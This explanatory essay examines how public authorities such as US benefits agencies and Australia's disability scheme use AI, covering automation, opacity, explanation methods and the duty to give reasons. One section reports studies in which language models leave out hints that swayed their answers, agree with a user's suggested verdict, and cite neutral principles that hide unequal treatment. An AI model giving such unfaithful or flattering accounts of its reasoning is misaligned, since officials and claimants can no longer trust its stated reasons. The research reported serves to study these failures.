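# Deciding with AI in Public Authority: Opacity, Responsibility and Human Judgement

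## What does it mean for a public authority to decide with AI?

A public authority is a body with legal power to decide matters that bind or affect people, such as a benefits agency, an immigration office, a police force or a court. An official is anyone who makes or signs a decision on the authority's behalf, including a judge. Authorities have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Besides calculating payments, the software now ranks applicants by likely outcome, picks passages out of medical files, drafts letters and, in some programmes, issues the decision itself. People loosely call all of this "AI", even programs that contain only rules a civil servant wrote down.

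### One decision, step by step

A disability benefit claim illustrates what a public authority's decision involves. The Social Security Administration (SSA), the US federal agency that pays pensions and disability benefits, receives about 2.2 million of these claims a year. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force of disability and technology experts, describes the process. A local field office takes the claim and a state examiner decides it. A claimant whose claim is denied can ask the state office to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge who works for the SSA, and then to the SSA's Appeals Council. Claimants waited 231 days for the first decision in August 2024, up from 110 days in 2017.

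The examiner starts by gathering facts, above all medical records, which SSA spends an estimated half a billion dollars a year to collect. Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, quotes an agency official as saying that complete records can now arrive within seconds or minutes. This data transfer needs no AI, but it adds to the demand for AI because one person's file can exceed 1,000 pages, most of it unstructured and much of it repeated from earlier visits.

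A statistical model also sorts the claims early on. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists it as Quick Disability Determinations in an inventory of its AI uses. The model scores each new application and picks out those where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain, so that staff can take them first. No claim is refused because of its score, but the score affects who waits. Claimants without health insurance or a fixed address are less likely to reach the fast queue because their records are thin.

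Next the examiner uses the evidence to assess what is wrong with the claimant and what work they can still do. Some state examiners use a program called IMAGEN, which organises the file and brings key medical evidence to the top. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a separate disability scheme for former soldiers, has a comparable tool. It compiles a summary sheet for the employee who sets the veteran's disability rating, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that a VA official told Congress automation spares staff from looking through thousands of pages. But an official who relies on the summary will not notice what it leaves out unless they also open the file. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), VA employees say that an automated claims-review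 tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

The official then applies the rule. In Social Security disability cases, the test is whether a medical condition that will last at least a year, or end in death, prevents the claimant from doing substantial work. Software easily handles the mechanical parts of that test, such as checking earnings, but other parts need judgement, such as deciding how much weight to give a claimant's account of pain. Disability law openly grants officials little discretion, in the strict sense of room to choose between permissible outcomes, but vague standards have a similar effect. For many years, some administrative law judges granted 10% of claims and others 90%. That spread has since narrowed, and differences between caseloads may explain part of it, but hardly all. AI affects this step indirectly, through the scores and summaries an official has already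 seen. VA expects to go further. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, lists "preliminary adjudication" among the tasks that VA thinks generative AI will be able to automate.

The authority must then give the claimant reasons, and SSA told the task force that it was exploring generative AI to help write its decisions. If the claimant appeals, a judge hears the case afresh, and a program called Insight checks the judge's draft opinion for weaknesses and inconsistencies. The Appeals Council uses the same program when it reviews judges' decisions.

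### What the system hands the official

These tools have little in common technically, and findings about one may not hold for another. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) reviewed 91 prominent papers on AI in government and judged that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. To address this, it proposes a typology of five classes, separated only where a technical difference changes what officials, citizens or auditors can do.

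In a hand-coded system, which some scholars would not call AI, people write the rules and the computer applies them. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes one that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses to grant monthly payments to the survivors of veterans who died of a service-related condition. The software scans the application and the death certificate, extracts the data and applies its rules. If the claim satisfies them all, the software produces the decision, authorises the payment and writes the letter. If not, the claim goes to an employee, who processes it in the ordinary way.

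A glass-box system learns its rules from past cases, and experts can read what it has learned. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The formula adds up weighted facts about a family and converts the sum into a probability, and an auditor can look up each weight. In a black-box system, even experts cannot understand the learned logic, usually because the model is too complex. Face recognition, which police forces use to match images of suspects, is a standard example.

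An official may not notice the difference between these two classes, since either way a number or a match appears on the screen. VA has a model to detect thieves redirecting veterans' payments to their own bank accounts, and it refers suspicious changes to investigators. Thomas does not say which class the model belongs to, but he reports that only one or two changes in 1,000 are fraudulent. That rate should strongly affect how an investigator reads a flag. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of honest changes, it would produce about ten false alarms for every one or two thefts.

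General-purpose systems, chiefly large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce summaries, drafts and answers to questions for officials. An outside company trains the model on broad data, and the authority adapts it to its own work. SSA gave its staff such a chatbot for summarising, drafting and research, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). Officials also use these models without permission, so an authority can be deciding with AI without knowing it. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services, several of whom described council staff secretly pasting confidential case notes into ChatGPT.

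Agentic systems carry out several steps towards a goal, such as querying databases or acting in other systems. An official may therefore receive a finished piece of work and need to check the whole process that produced it, not just one output. Public examples are still limited. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of Estonia's Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-coded rules. It is still some way from deciding benefit claims, but its developers are adding a language model that can fetch information from state databases on a citizen's behalf. In the longer term, they want it to coordinate the agents of different agencies.

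### From support to automation

The class of technology does not determine who decides. VA's death-benefit software is the simplest kind in the typology and works with no human involvement, while a far more sophisticated language model may be used only to tidy an official's notes. In decision support, a system scores, sorts, summarises or recommends, and an official decides. A fully automated decision takes effect without any official judging the individual case.

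Authorities tend to say that their AI supports human decisions. A senior VA technology official told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. Yet VA OIG estimated that the software had granted some 8,100 death claims by itself in the year to August 2024. Both statements can be true, because a survivor's claim is not a disability claim, but a legislator could easily have missed the distinction. A 2022 statute required VA to plan for automation that "should not be end-to-end", and VA OIG found that the plan VA sent to Congress did not disclose that some of its automation was end-to-end.

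VA lets the death-benefit software grant claims but never refuse them. This protects claimants from the worst error, a wrongful automated refusal, but not from every error. VA OIG found automated grants with the wrong start date and others that left out an allowance for a survivor's care.

Australia has planned an arrangement that is harder to classify. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for the support of about 750,000 disabled people. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) reports on an internal briefing about a new way of setting these people's budgets. An assessor interviews the participant and enters the answers into an assessment tool, and a computer generates the budget. A second official, the delegate, signs it and may ask for a new assessment, but may not change the amount. "It's not a recommendation," a director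 told staff. Under the existing system, computer tools also produce a draft plan, but staff can amend it.

The agency denies that this is automation. In July 2026 the NDIS repeated that trained staff, "not automated systems", would approve plans under the new process, which it still described as forthcoming. In *AI in the NDIS*, Barrett asks a more useful question: "Can a human being change the number?" Staff were told that nobody could do so directly. Even the appeals tribunal, which can now rewrite a plan itself, could only send the case back to the agency for reassessment. The Australian Department of Health's *New framework planning* provides for a report to each participant explaining how the budget was reached. This helps the participant understand the figure but gives no official the power to correct it.

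Decision support can also turn into automation even when no rule provides for it. If officials are free to reject a system's recommendations but approve every one unread, each claimant gets the same result as under full automation. A high approval rate does not prove that this has happened, because the recommendations may be good. The system is still only supporting the decision if the official would have departed from its recommendation had the file contradicted it. To do that, officials need time, access to the file and some resistance to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even against the available evidence.

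### Where the discretion went

Before computers, front-line staff had most of the freedom to adapt rules to individual cases. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because general rules never quite fit and heavy caseloads force staff to choose whom to attend to. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed this. In the "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials still handled cases, but electronic forms and prompts guided them. In the "system-level" bureaucracy, software processed routine cases from start to finish, and the people who designed the software and translated the law into code now had the real influence over outcomes.

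VA's death claims fit the second description closely. Staff in the pension service wrote the rules and the technology office programmed them. In April 2020 an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when the software had used other evidence. The pension service judged that the letters met the legal duty and took no action. VA OIG reviewed decisions from 2023 and 2024 and estimated that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 broke the law on documenting evidence, although most of the grants were justified. A designer's mistake recurs in every case until someone changes the rule, not just in the cases one careless clerk handles. When the rule is right, this consistency is a strength, because nobody's claim depends on which judge they are assigned.

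In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy expect AI to push the shift further. They use "artificial discretion" to mean machines carrying out tasks that involve nontrivial decisions. They see gains in scale, cost and quality, but also serious concerns about equity and manageability. Machine learning also makes it harder to identify who now holds discretion. The developers of a risk model choose the data, the outcome to predict and the score that triggers action, and these choices produce the rule without anyone writing it. With a language model, an outside company has made many of the choices before the authority signs a contract.

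### Authority, responsibility, accountability, liability

Making decisions in this way requires distinguishing four ideas that people often confuse. Authority is the right to decide, which the law attaches to an office. Responsibility means being the one to whom the decision is attributed as its author. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify the decision to someone who can impose consequences. Legal liability is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty, such as an order to pay compensation.

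In the VA case, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs has statutory authority over claims. Responsibility for the missing evidence lists seems to lie with the people who wrote the rules and those who left the reported defect unfixed, and perhaps with their managers. The agency is accountable to its inspector general and to Congress. Whether anyone is liable to a survivor who received a defective letter is a separate legal question, and the answer could be no even if authority, responsibility and accountability were all beyond dispute. Rystrøm and colleagues define accountability as the attribution of public action to a responsible actor who can answer for it, which combines responsibility and accountability. Different people can hold the two. A minister answers for decisions that other people made, and a programmer can cause thousands of errors without ever having to explain them to anyone outside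 the office. At the Australian briefing, a staff member said it "wasn't actually clear who was making the decision about funding". She was asking about responsibility, so naming the person who signs would not have answered her.

The dispute is whether people should decide with AI or cede judgement to it. Ceding judgement means letting the system's output settle the matter, either by rule or because officials approve it without examination. Those who favour this can cite the 231-day wait and the judges who granted 10% or 90% of claims. They add that if a system is more accurate than the officials who use it, officials who overrule it will make decisions worse on average. Their opponents reply that designers cannot foresee every case, and that a person subject to public power is entitled to a decision that a human being has judged and can defend. That reply depends on officials examining decisions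 before they sign them. The Australian plan would suit neither side very well, since it keeps the expense of a human approver but leaves the approver little to do except check that someone filled in the assessment correctly.

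## Why are algorithmic decisions opaque, and how far can they be explained?

An algorithmic decision is opaque to someone with a stake in it if they cannot find out how or why the system produced its output. Opacity therefore varies from person to person. A claimant may not know that a risk score exists, while the developer can print every number in the model. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of learned models. Public authorities often have a fourth, institutional source, because knowledge of the process is split among so many people and suppliers that nobody knows all of it.

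### Who is in the dark, and what would help

Some systems are opaque because somebody who could explain them keeps them secret. Companies protect their products from competitors, and fraud investigators have good reason to hide their criteria. If VA published what triggers its model for spotting redirected payments, thieves would avoid those triggers. Secrecy prevents citizens from learning how a system reaches its results, and when a supplier keeps its formula secret, the official and the authority cannot find out either. Some US judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes the questionnaire behind the score, which covers criminal record, behaviour and personal characteristics.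 The developer has treated the formula as a trade secret, so judges cannot see how the score was calculated. The remedy is disclosure, though not necessarily to everyone. An authority can write access into the contract, an auditor can inspect the model in confidence, and some governments list their systems in public registers.

Disclosing how a system works does little for people who lack the technical knowledge to understand it, including citizens, most officials and sometimes the managers who bought the system. Barot divides the official's job into understanding the output, including its scale and critical thresholds, and judging whether it is right. She cites a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes in which people given reliable marketing forecasts tended to ignore them or make them worse by adjusting them. A bare number gave them little basis for questioning the forecast. Training and better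 documentation help officials. Barot suggests that developers tell users what they designed the system for, how they tested it, and on which tasks it tends to do badly. Claimants can hardly learn statistics before they appeal, so they will need an adviser or an independent expert.

A model can be so complex that even its developers, who can see every number in it, cannot state the rule it follows. Publishing the model or training people to read it therefore does not solve the problem. An authority can choose a simpler model or apply an explanation method, which gives an account of the output after the fact. It can also test the system from outside by varying the cases it receives and observing how the output changes.

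Institutional opacity can arise even when every part of the system is simple, as with VA's death-benefit software, where one office wrote the rules and another programmed them. General-purpose models involve more organisations. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the model's developer, the platform provider and the authority each control only part of the outcome. When an output is biased, it is hard to tell whether the training data, the model's design or the authority's instructions caused it. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026), the British government built Consult, a tool for sorting responses to public consultations, in-house but on top of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The civil servants who built it can describe their instructions to the model but not how OpenAI trained it.

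New York City's MyCity chatbot shows how such a division of labour can fail. The city offered it to business owners as a guide to local rules, but it wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this error to the city relying on an outside company's model without testing it enough on local law. The remedy for institutional opacity is mostly paperwork. One named team needs a full map of the process, from the data sources and model version to the thresholds and the staff who act on the output. The team also needs a log of every change and a contractual right to the supplier's documentation.

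### How a model ends up without a readable rule

Suppose a benefits agency wants to predict which claims contain an overpayment. Its developers collect past claims, with the facts of each and whether investigators found an overpayment. They start with a formula whose weights are arbitrary, use it to score the past claims, and measure how far the scores are from the investigators' findings. A program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. Nobody writes the resulting rule, but if the formula is a logistic regression with a dozen inputs, like a small version of Allegheny County's child-welfare model, anyone with some training can read its dozen weights.

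A neural network learns in much the same way, but it has layers of intermediate values between the facts and the score. Each intermediate value mixes many inputs and passes the result through a curve, so the effect of one fact can depend on others. The next layer mixes those results again. Late filing therefore has no single weight. It affects the score through thousands or millions of paths, and its effect differs from claimant to claimant. Burrell gave the example of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for loops and bars, but the network's intermediate values did not correspond to such parts.

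Opacity makes errors hard to find and remove. Amazon built a tool to screen job applications and trained it on ten years of CVs. The tool penalised applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. Rystrøm and colleagues explain that the bias came from many weak signals in combination, so there was no single rule for an auditor to find.

However, readability is a matter of degree. A regression with thousands of variables, or a set of thousands of interacting hand-written rules, can be as hard to follow as a neural network. Understanding a rule also doesn't guarantee seeing how it affects people. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a benefits rule that rejects anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Every official could understand the rule and still miss that it may exclude women who took maternity leave.

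### Dividing a score among its causes

The best-known explanation methods use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the score. One of them, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most. The sum is a readable approximation of how the model behaves near that case. Another, SHAP, uses the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, typically the model's average score, then reveals the facts about the claimant one at a time, records how far each moves the score, and averages the results over every possible order.

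Here is an invented breakdown for a claim that the agency's model has flagged for investigation:

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 |
| Late filing | +0.30 |
| Address changes | +0.17 |
| Long employment | −0.05 |
| Total score | 0.62 |

An official can see from this explanation that late filing contributed most to the score, and so can check the filing date first. If the postmark shows that the claim was filed on time, the model used false information and the score is unreliable as it stands.

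These figures can mislead, though, when factors interact. Suppose that in this model late filing alone adds 0.20 and address changes alone add 0.07, but the two together add 0.47. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination. SHAP splits it evenly, which gives late filing 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and address changes 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17, as in the table. An official might conclude that the same claimant would have scored 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32 by filing on time. The model would in fact have given 0.22, because filing on time also removes the combined effect. Complex models are useful largely because they can capture such effects. LIME and SHAP, however, both assume a linear structure, in which separate contributions simply add up, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

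Even a perfect breakdown would not show whether late filing is a lawful ground for suspicion. In the model's data, late filers had more overpayments. But the statute may not mention late filing, or the claimant may have filed late because of the illness the benefit is for. Lawyers and political critics of explanations, such as the theorist Zeynep Pamuk, both care about this difference between what caused a decision and what justifies it.

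The breakdown also does not show whether the score is right. It would divide up 0.62 in the same way if the correct figure were 0.10. The score can be taken to mean that about 62 in 100 similar claims contain an overpayment only if someone has compared earlier scores with what investigators found. Even then, this claimant may be one of the other 38. The table cannot include facts the model never received, such as a month in hospital, however important they are.

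### "Had you filed on time"

A counterfactual explanation tells the claimant what would have changed the result, such as "had you filed on time, you would not have been flagged." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the technique for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that moves the output across the threshold. If the agency flags every claim that scores 0.50 or more, filing on time would have kept the claimant from being flagged by lowering the score to 0.22.

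This kind of explanation is attractive because the authority need not reveal the model and the claimant need not understand it. It gives the claimant something to dispute ("I did file on time") or to do differently next year, which is probably more useful to them than a table of decimals.

But several such sentences are usually true. Without the address changes, the same claimant would have scored 0.35, so "had you not moved house" is just as accurate. Whoever chooses between the two decides what the claimant learns, and an authority might prefer to mention the missed deadline. Picking the smallest change still requires someone to decide whether one late form is a smaller change than two house moves. Some counterfactuals, such as "had you been ten years younger", are also useless as advice. And the sentence holds only for the present model, so if the agency retrains it, a claimant who files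 on time next year may still receive a flag.

Language models can write counterfactuals about their own answers, but not very reliably. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that, unless asked for the smallest sufficient change, models proposed changes that altered the answer but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest, they often proposed one that did not alter the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports better results for large models, which more often named edits that changed their decisions. But one way of prompting made the explanations more like human ones and less faithful.

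### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks authorities should not need these techniques. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an after-the-fact explanation must misdescribe the model in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, the authority could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten, and the official cannot tell which cases those are.

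Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. Her example was a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Defendants can see that the list treats young men differently from young women and object to it, which they could not do if the formula were secret or unreadable.

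Others reply that some tasks need complex models. Nobody has a short list of rules for matching faces or summarising a 1,000-page medical file. Rystrøm and colleagues add that simple models can be unfair, because they often reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority well, even though they fit minorities and unusual cases poorly. They regard some trade-off between flexibility and readability as inevitable.

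Authorities can test this disagreement for much of what they predict. Benefit records are mostly dates, amounts and categories, the kind of data for which Rudin's case is strongest. An authority can train a readable model and a complex one on the same records and compare their errors, overall and for small groups. If the complex model is hardly better, the loss of readability seems hard to justify. If it makes far fewer errors for, say, disabled claimants, the authority has to weigh that improvement against the loss of readability.

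### When a language model gives its own reasons

An official can ask a language model for the reasons behind its answer and will receive a fluent reply. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call such text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Even a correct answer can come with unfaithful reasoning. Barot cites a 2024 study of a model that diagnosed illnesses from medical images, sometimes more accurately than doctors. The model misread images often enough that some of its correct diagnoses came with faulty reasoning. A doctor who noticed the faulty reasoning might reject a correct diagnosis.

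Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The hint appeared in the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25% of such cases, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so an official should not take detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

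Those models are now old, and the figures vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found that they acknowledged hints at rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' intermediate reasoning but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are what an official normally reads. Models were also among the least likely to acknowledge a hint when the user had suggested an answer, doing so 53.9% of the time. An official who writes "this claimant looks ineligible to me, do you agree?" may get agreement, with reasons that leave out the official's influence.

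There is a serious dispute about what such tests measure. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 responses by three methods and got overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test mistakes an incomplete account for an unfaithful one, because a model computes many things in parallel and any prose account must leave some out. They re-examined explanations that had failed the hint test by making the model unlearn one reasoning step and checking whether its answer changed. In one small model, at least half of the explanations they could examine contained a step that affected the answer. They also generated 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch of 16 would mention the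 hint. With the professor's hint, that chance was close to 90% for one model, but with hints in hidden data, larger batches barely raised it.

This seems right as a point about research methods, but it is less reassuring for an official, who usually reads one explanation, not 16. If that explanation omits the reason that decided the case, the file is misleading, whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

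Mayne and colleagues took a more practical approach and asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second model saw the first one's answer about, say, a heart patient, and had to predict its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. It did this both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

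(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation provides 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 ÷ 0.30). Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, this share ranged from 11% to about 37%. These results are evidence against dismissing such explanations altogether. But most of the benefit did not depend on a model having special access to its own workings. When a different model that had given the same answer wrote the explanation, the share was only about two to four percentage points lower.

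Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma about a car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve. A public authority would worry about a neutral principle hiding unequal treatment in this way. This case was not typical, though. In the income and cancer predictions that the researchers examined closely, misleading explanations had more to do with ordinary factors such as education or radiation therapy than with race or sex.

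People may not notice when an explanation is misleading. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answers more accurately, and became more confident, when they had its explanations. Whether that added confidence helps or does harm depends on whether the explanation is good.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If a claimant complains in March about a decision made in January, asking the model again produces a new text, not a record of what happened in January, so the authority would need to have kept the original output. Even that output may not show how the model reached its answer, because a model may settle on an answer early and go on writing. Work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning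 is more trustworthy on tasks the model could not solve without it, and routine casework may often be easier than that.

### Evidence an official can check

An official deciding a disability claim may not need to know how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model's summary of the medical file contains the sentence "the claimant can stand for six hours a day". An account of the model's reasoning would explain why it wrote that, but a citation to page 412 of the file lets the official check whether it is true by reading what the doctor wrote. The result of that check does not depend on whether the model's reasoning was faithful, or even intelligible.

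This is a great advantage, but only if someone opens the cited page. A language model can cite a document that does not exist, or a real page that does not support the claim. Barot warns that these systems can insert an invented name or fact into an otherwise correct text, where it looks as plausible as the rest. A citation that nobody follows is worse than none, because it makes an unchecked claim look checked. Researchers have tested recommendations with citations in a court experiment. Whether such recommendations make officials more accurate is a separate question from whether officials can check them.

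Citations also let the official check only what the summary includes. A summary may cite page 412 for a figure of six hours and omit a later report on page 790 that gives the figure as two. Every citation could then be correct and the summary still badly wrong. To catch this, the official has to search the file for contrary evidence, or at least read a part of it that the model did not select.

A citation also cannot support a prediction in the way it supports a fact. The official in the overpayment case can check the filing date and the address changes against the claimant's file, but nothing in the file shows that the claim has a 62% chance of containing an overpayment. That number comes from other people's cases, and the only evidence for it is the model's record on claims whose outcome is already known. That record is not in the file, so the official depends on the authority to have compiled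 it.

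## Why does a public authority owe reasons?

An authority that has compiled its model's record can tell a claimant how often similar flags proved right. Patients accept similar evidence in medicine. If trials show that one treatment works better than another, most people will take the better one even when no doctor can explain why it works. The political philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, attributes this to conditions that public decisions often fail to meet. Researchers can measure what a treatment does, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both doctors and patients want the patient to recover. When a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

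Testing is sometimes feasible. A benefits agency can investigate a random sample of claims, flagged and unflagged, to estimate how often its fraud model is wrong. Trust and shared interests are harder to establish, because the claimant wants the payments to continue and the agency uses the model to find payments it can stop.

### Nowhere else to go

A benefits agency can stop a payment and demand past payments back, and the claimant has no other agency to try, whereas a patient can ignore a doctor's advice or ask for a second opinion. People in the claimant's position need reasons so that they can comply with the rules, contest mistakes, and judge as voters whether officials are using their powers as the legislature intended.

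Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, made all of this difficult. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and used this fortnightly average to decide whether they had been overpaid. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would treat them as having earned the average, A$1,000, in fortnights when they had earned nothing, and could send them a debt notice. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

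For Lazar, the explanation also showed that the government was applying a rule it had no right to apply. But Robodebt is an easy case for both philosophers, because its rule can be stated in one sentence and anyone with a set of payslips could see what was wrong with it. Publishing a neural network's weights would not have helped claimants in the same way.

### The principle of publicity

These complaints appeal to the principle of publicity, which requires an authority to have reasons that connect its decision with the law and the facts of the case, and to make those reasons accessible to the person affected and to others with a stake. Publicity differs from transparency in the usual sense, which is access to information about how an authority works. An agency could publish its source code, its contracts and the minutes of every meeting without giving any claimant a reason. A court can close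 a child's trial to the public and still give the child full reasons.

One defence of the principle comes from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argued that the state must treat citizens as equals in a way they can see. People disagree about what justice requires and tend to misjudge other people's interests, so citizens have little reason to trust a bare assurance of fairness from those in power. Christiano was writing mainly about legislatures, but officials apply what legislatures decide, and without reasons nobody can tell whether a refusal follows the statute.

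Machine-learned decisions are hard to reconcile with either half of the principle. The overpayment model's score of 0.62 is based on other people's claims. It could justify looking at a claim early, because the agency has to check some claims first and the investigation will turn up facts about the claimant, but it could not justify stopping the benefit. The legal question is whether this claimant received too much money, and resembling people who did does not settle it. Officials also generalise from past cases, and a tired one may refuse a late filer out of habit, but that is a lapse in an official, whereas a predictive model consists entirely of such generalisations.

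Accessibility suffers because even a model's developers may be unable to state the rule it applies. How much this matters depends on what the model replaces. A border officer can hardly explain how they match a traveller's face to a passport photograph, so few reasons are lost when a machine does the same job, but many are lost when a model replaces a caseworker's written assessment. An authority may be able to accept some unexplained steps if it can publicly defend its decision to use the model and if people can appeal to someone who decides on stated grounds.

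### Legitimacy, self-advocacy and algocracy

Lazar starts from power, which he defines as one-way control over other people's prospects, options or attitudes. Even when the powerful pursue good ends, he thinks, we can ask how they use their power and who gave them the right to it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In high-stakes matters, a body may normally govern people only if it follows proper procedures and has the community's authorisation.
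2. It meets those conditions only if reasonably competent citizens can find out that it does.
3. They can find that out only if the body can explain its decisions.
4. So a body that governs must be able to explain its decisions to the political community.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. When one of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop, you cannot tell a constable from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority at all. The practical conclusion holds even if they do have authority and merely cannot prove it, because citizens who cannot tell whether officials are keeping within their powers cannot hold them to those powers.

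He argues that citizens need to know which rules the system applied, what data it used, whether it treats like cases alike, and which people made the choices that led to the result. They also need to know how robust the result is. If the developers could have chosen a model that was equally accurate overall but would have cleared a claimant, that claimant was flagged partly by bad luck. None of this requires explaining every weight in a neural network. Where publishing this information would help people cheat, the authority can explain itself in confidence to elected representatives.

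Because the duty is to the community, Lazar asks only that authorities be able to explain their decisions if called on, not that they explain each one. Someone whose payments have stopped may want more than that, and Vredenburgh argues for a right to it. The argument turns on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and challenge mistakes:

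1. People have a right to a protection if a weighty, widespread interest under threat requires it and the cost is tolerable.
2. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, and opacity threatens it.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it, and their cost is tolerable.
4. So people subject to such institutions have a right to explanations.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection to premise 3 that people need only evidence of wrongdoing. Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not know what to do with a score alone. They need to know the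 rule and why anyone thought it appropriate.

People may also need help to use what they learn, so Vredenburgh proposes that institutions provide free experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers. After Indiana automated its welfare applications, a state senator complained that people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could no longer call a caseworker to ask which paper or signature was missing.

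The claim about cost is weaker. It relies partly on computer scientists being able to produce simplified versions of complex models cheaply, but Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations applies to those versions. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be impossible to simplify usefully. The right to explanation rules out such a system if it distributes serious harms or entitlements and gives people no chance to learn how to comply. Disability benefits are an entitlement, so this could rule out much machine learning for deciding who gets them.

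The legal scholar John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, worries less about the single claimant than about how much of government people will still be able to follow. "Algocracy" is his term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people take part in decisions. He compares it to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. This is efficient, but workers cannot find their way around the stock without the software's directions. He fears that public decisions could go the same way:

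1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

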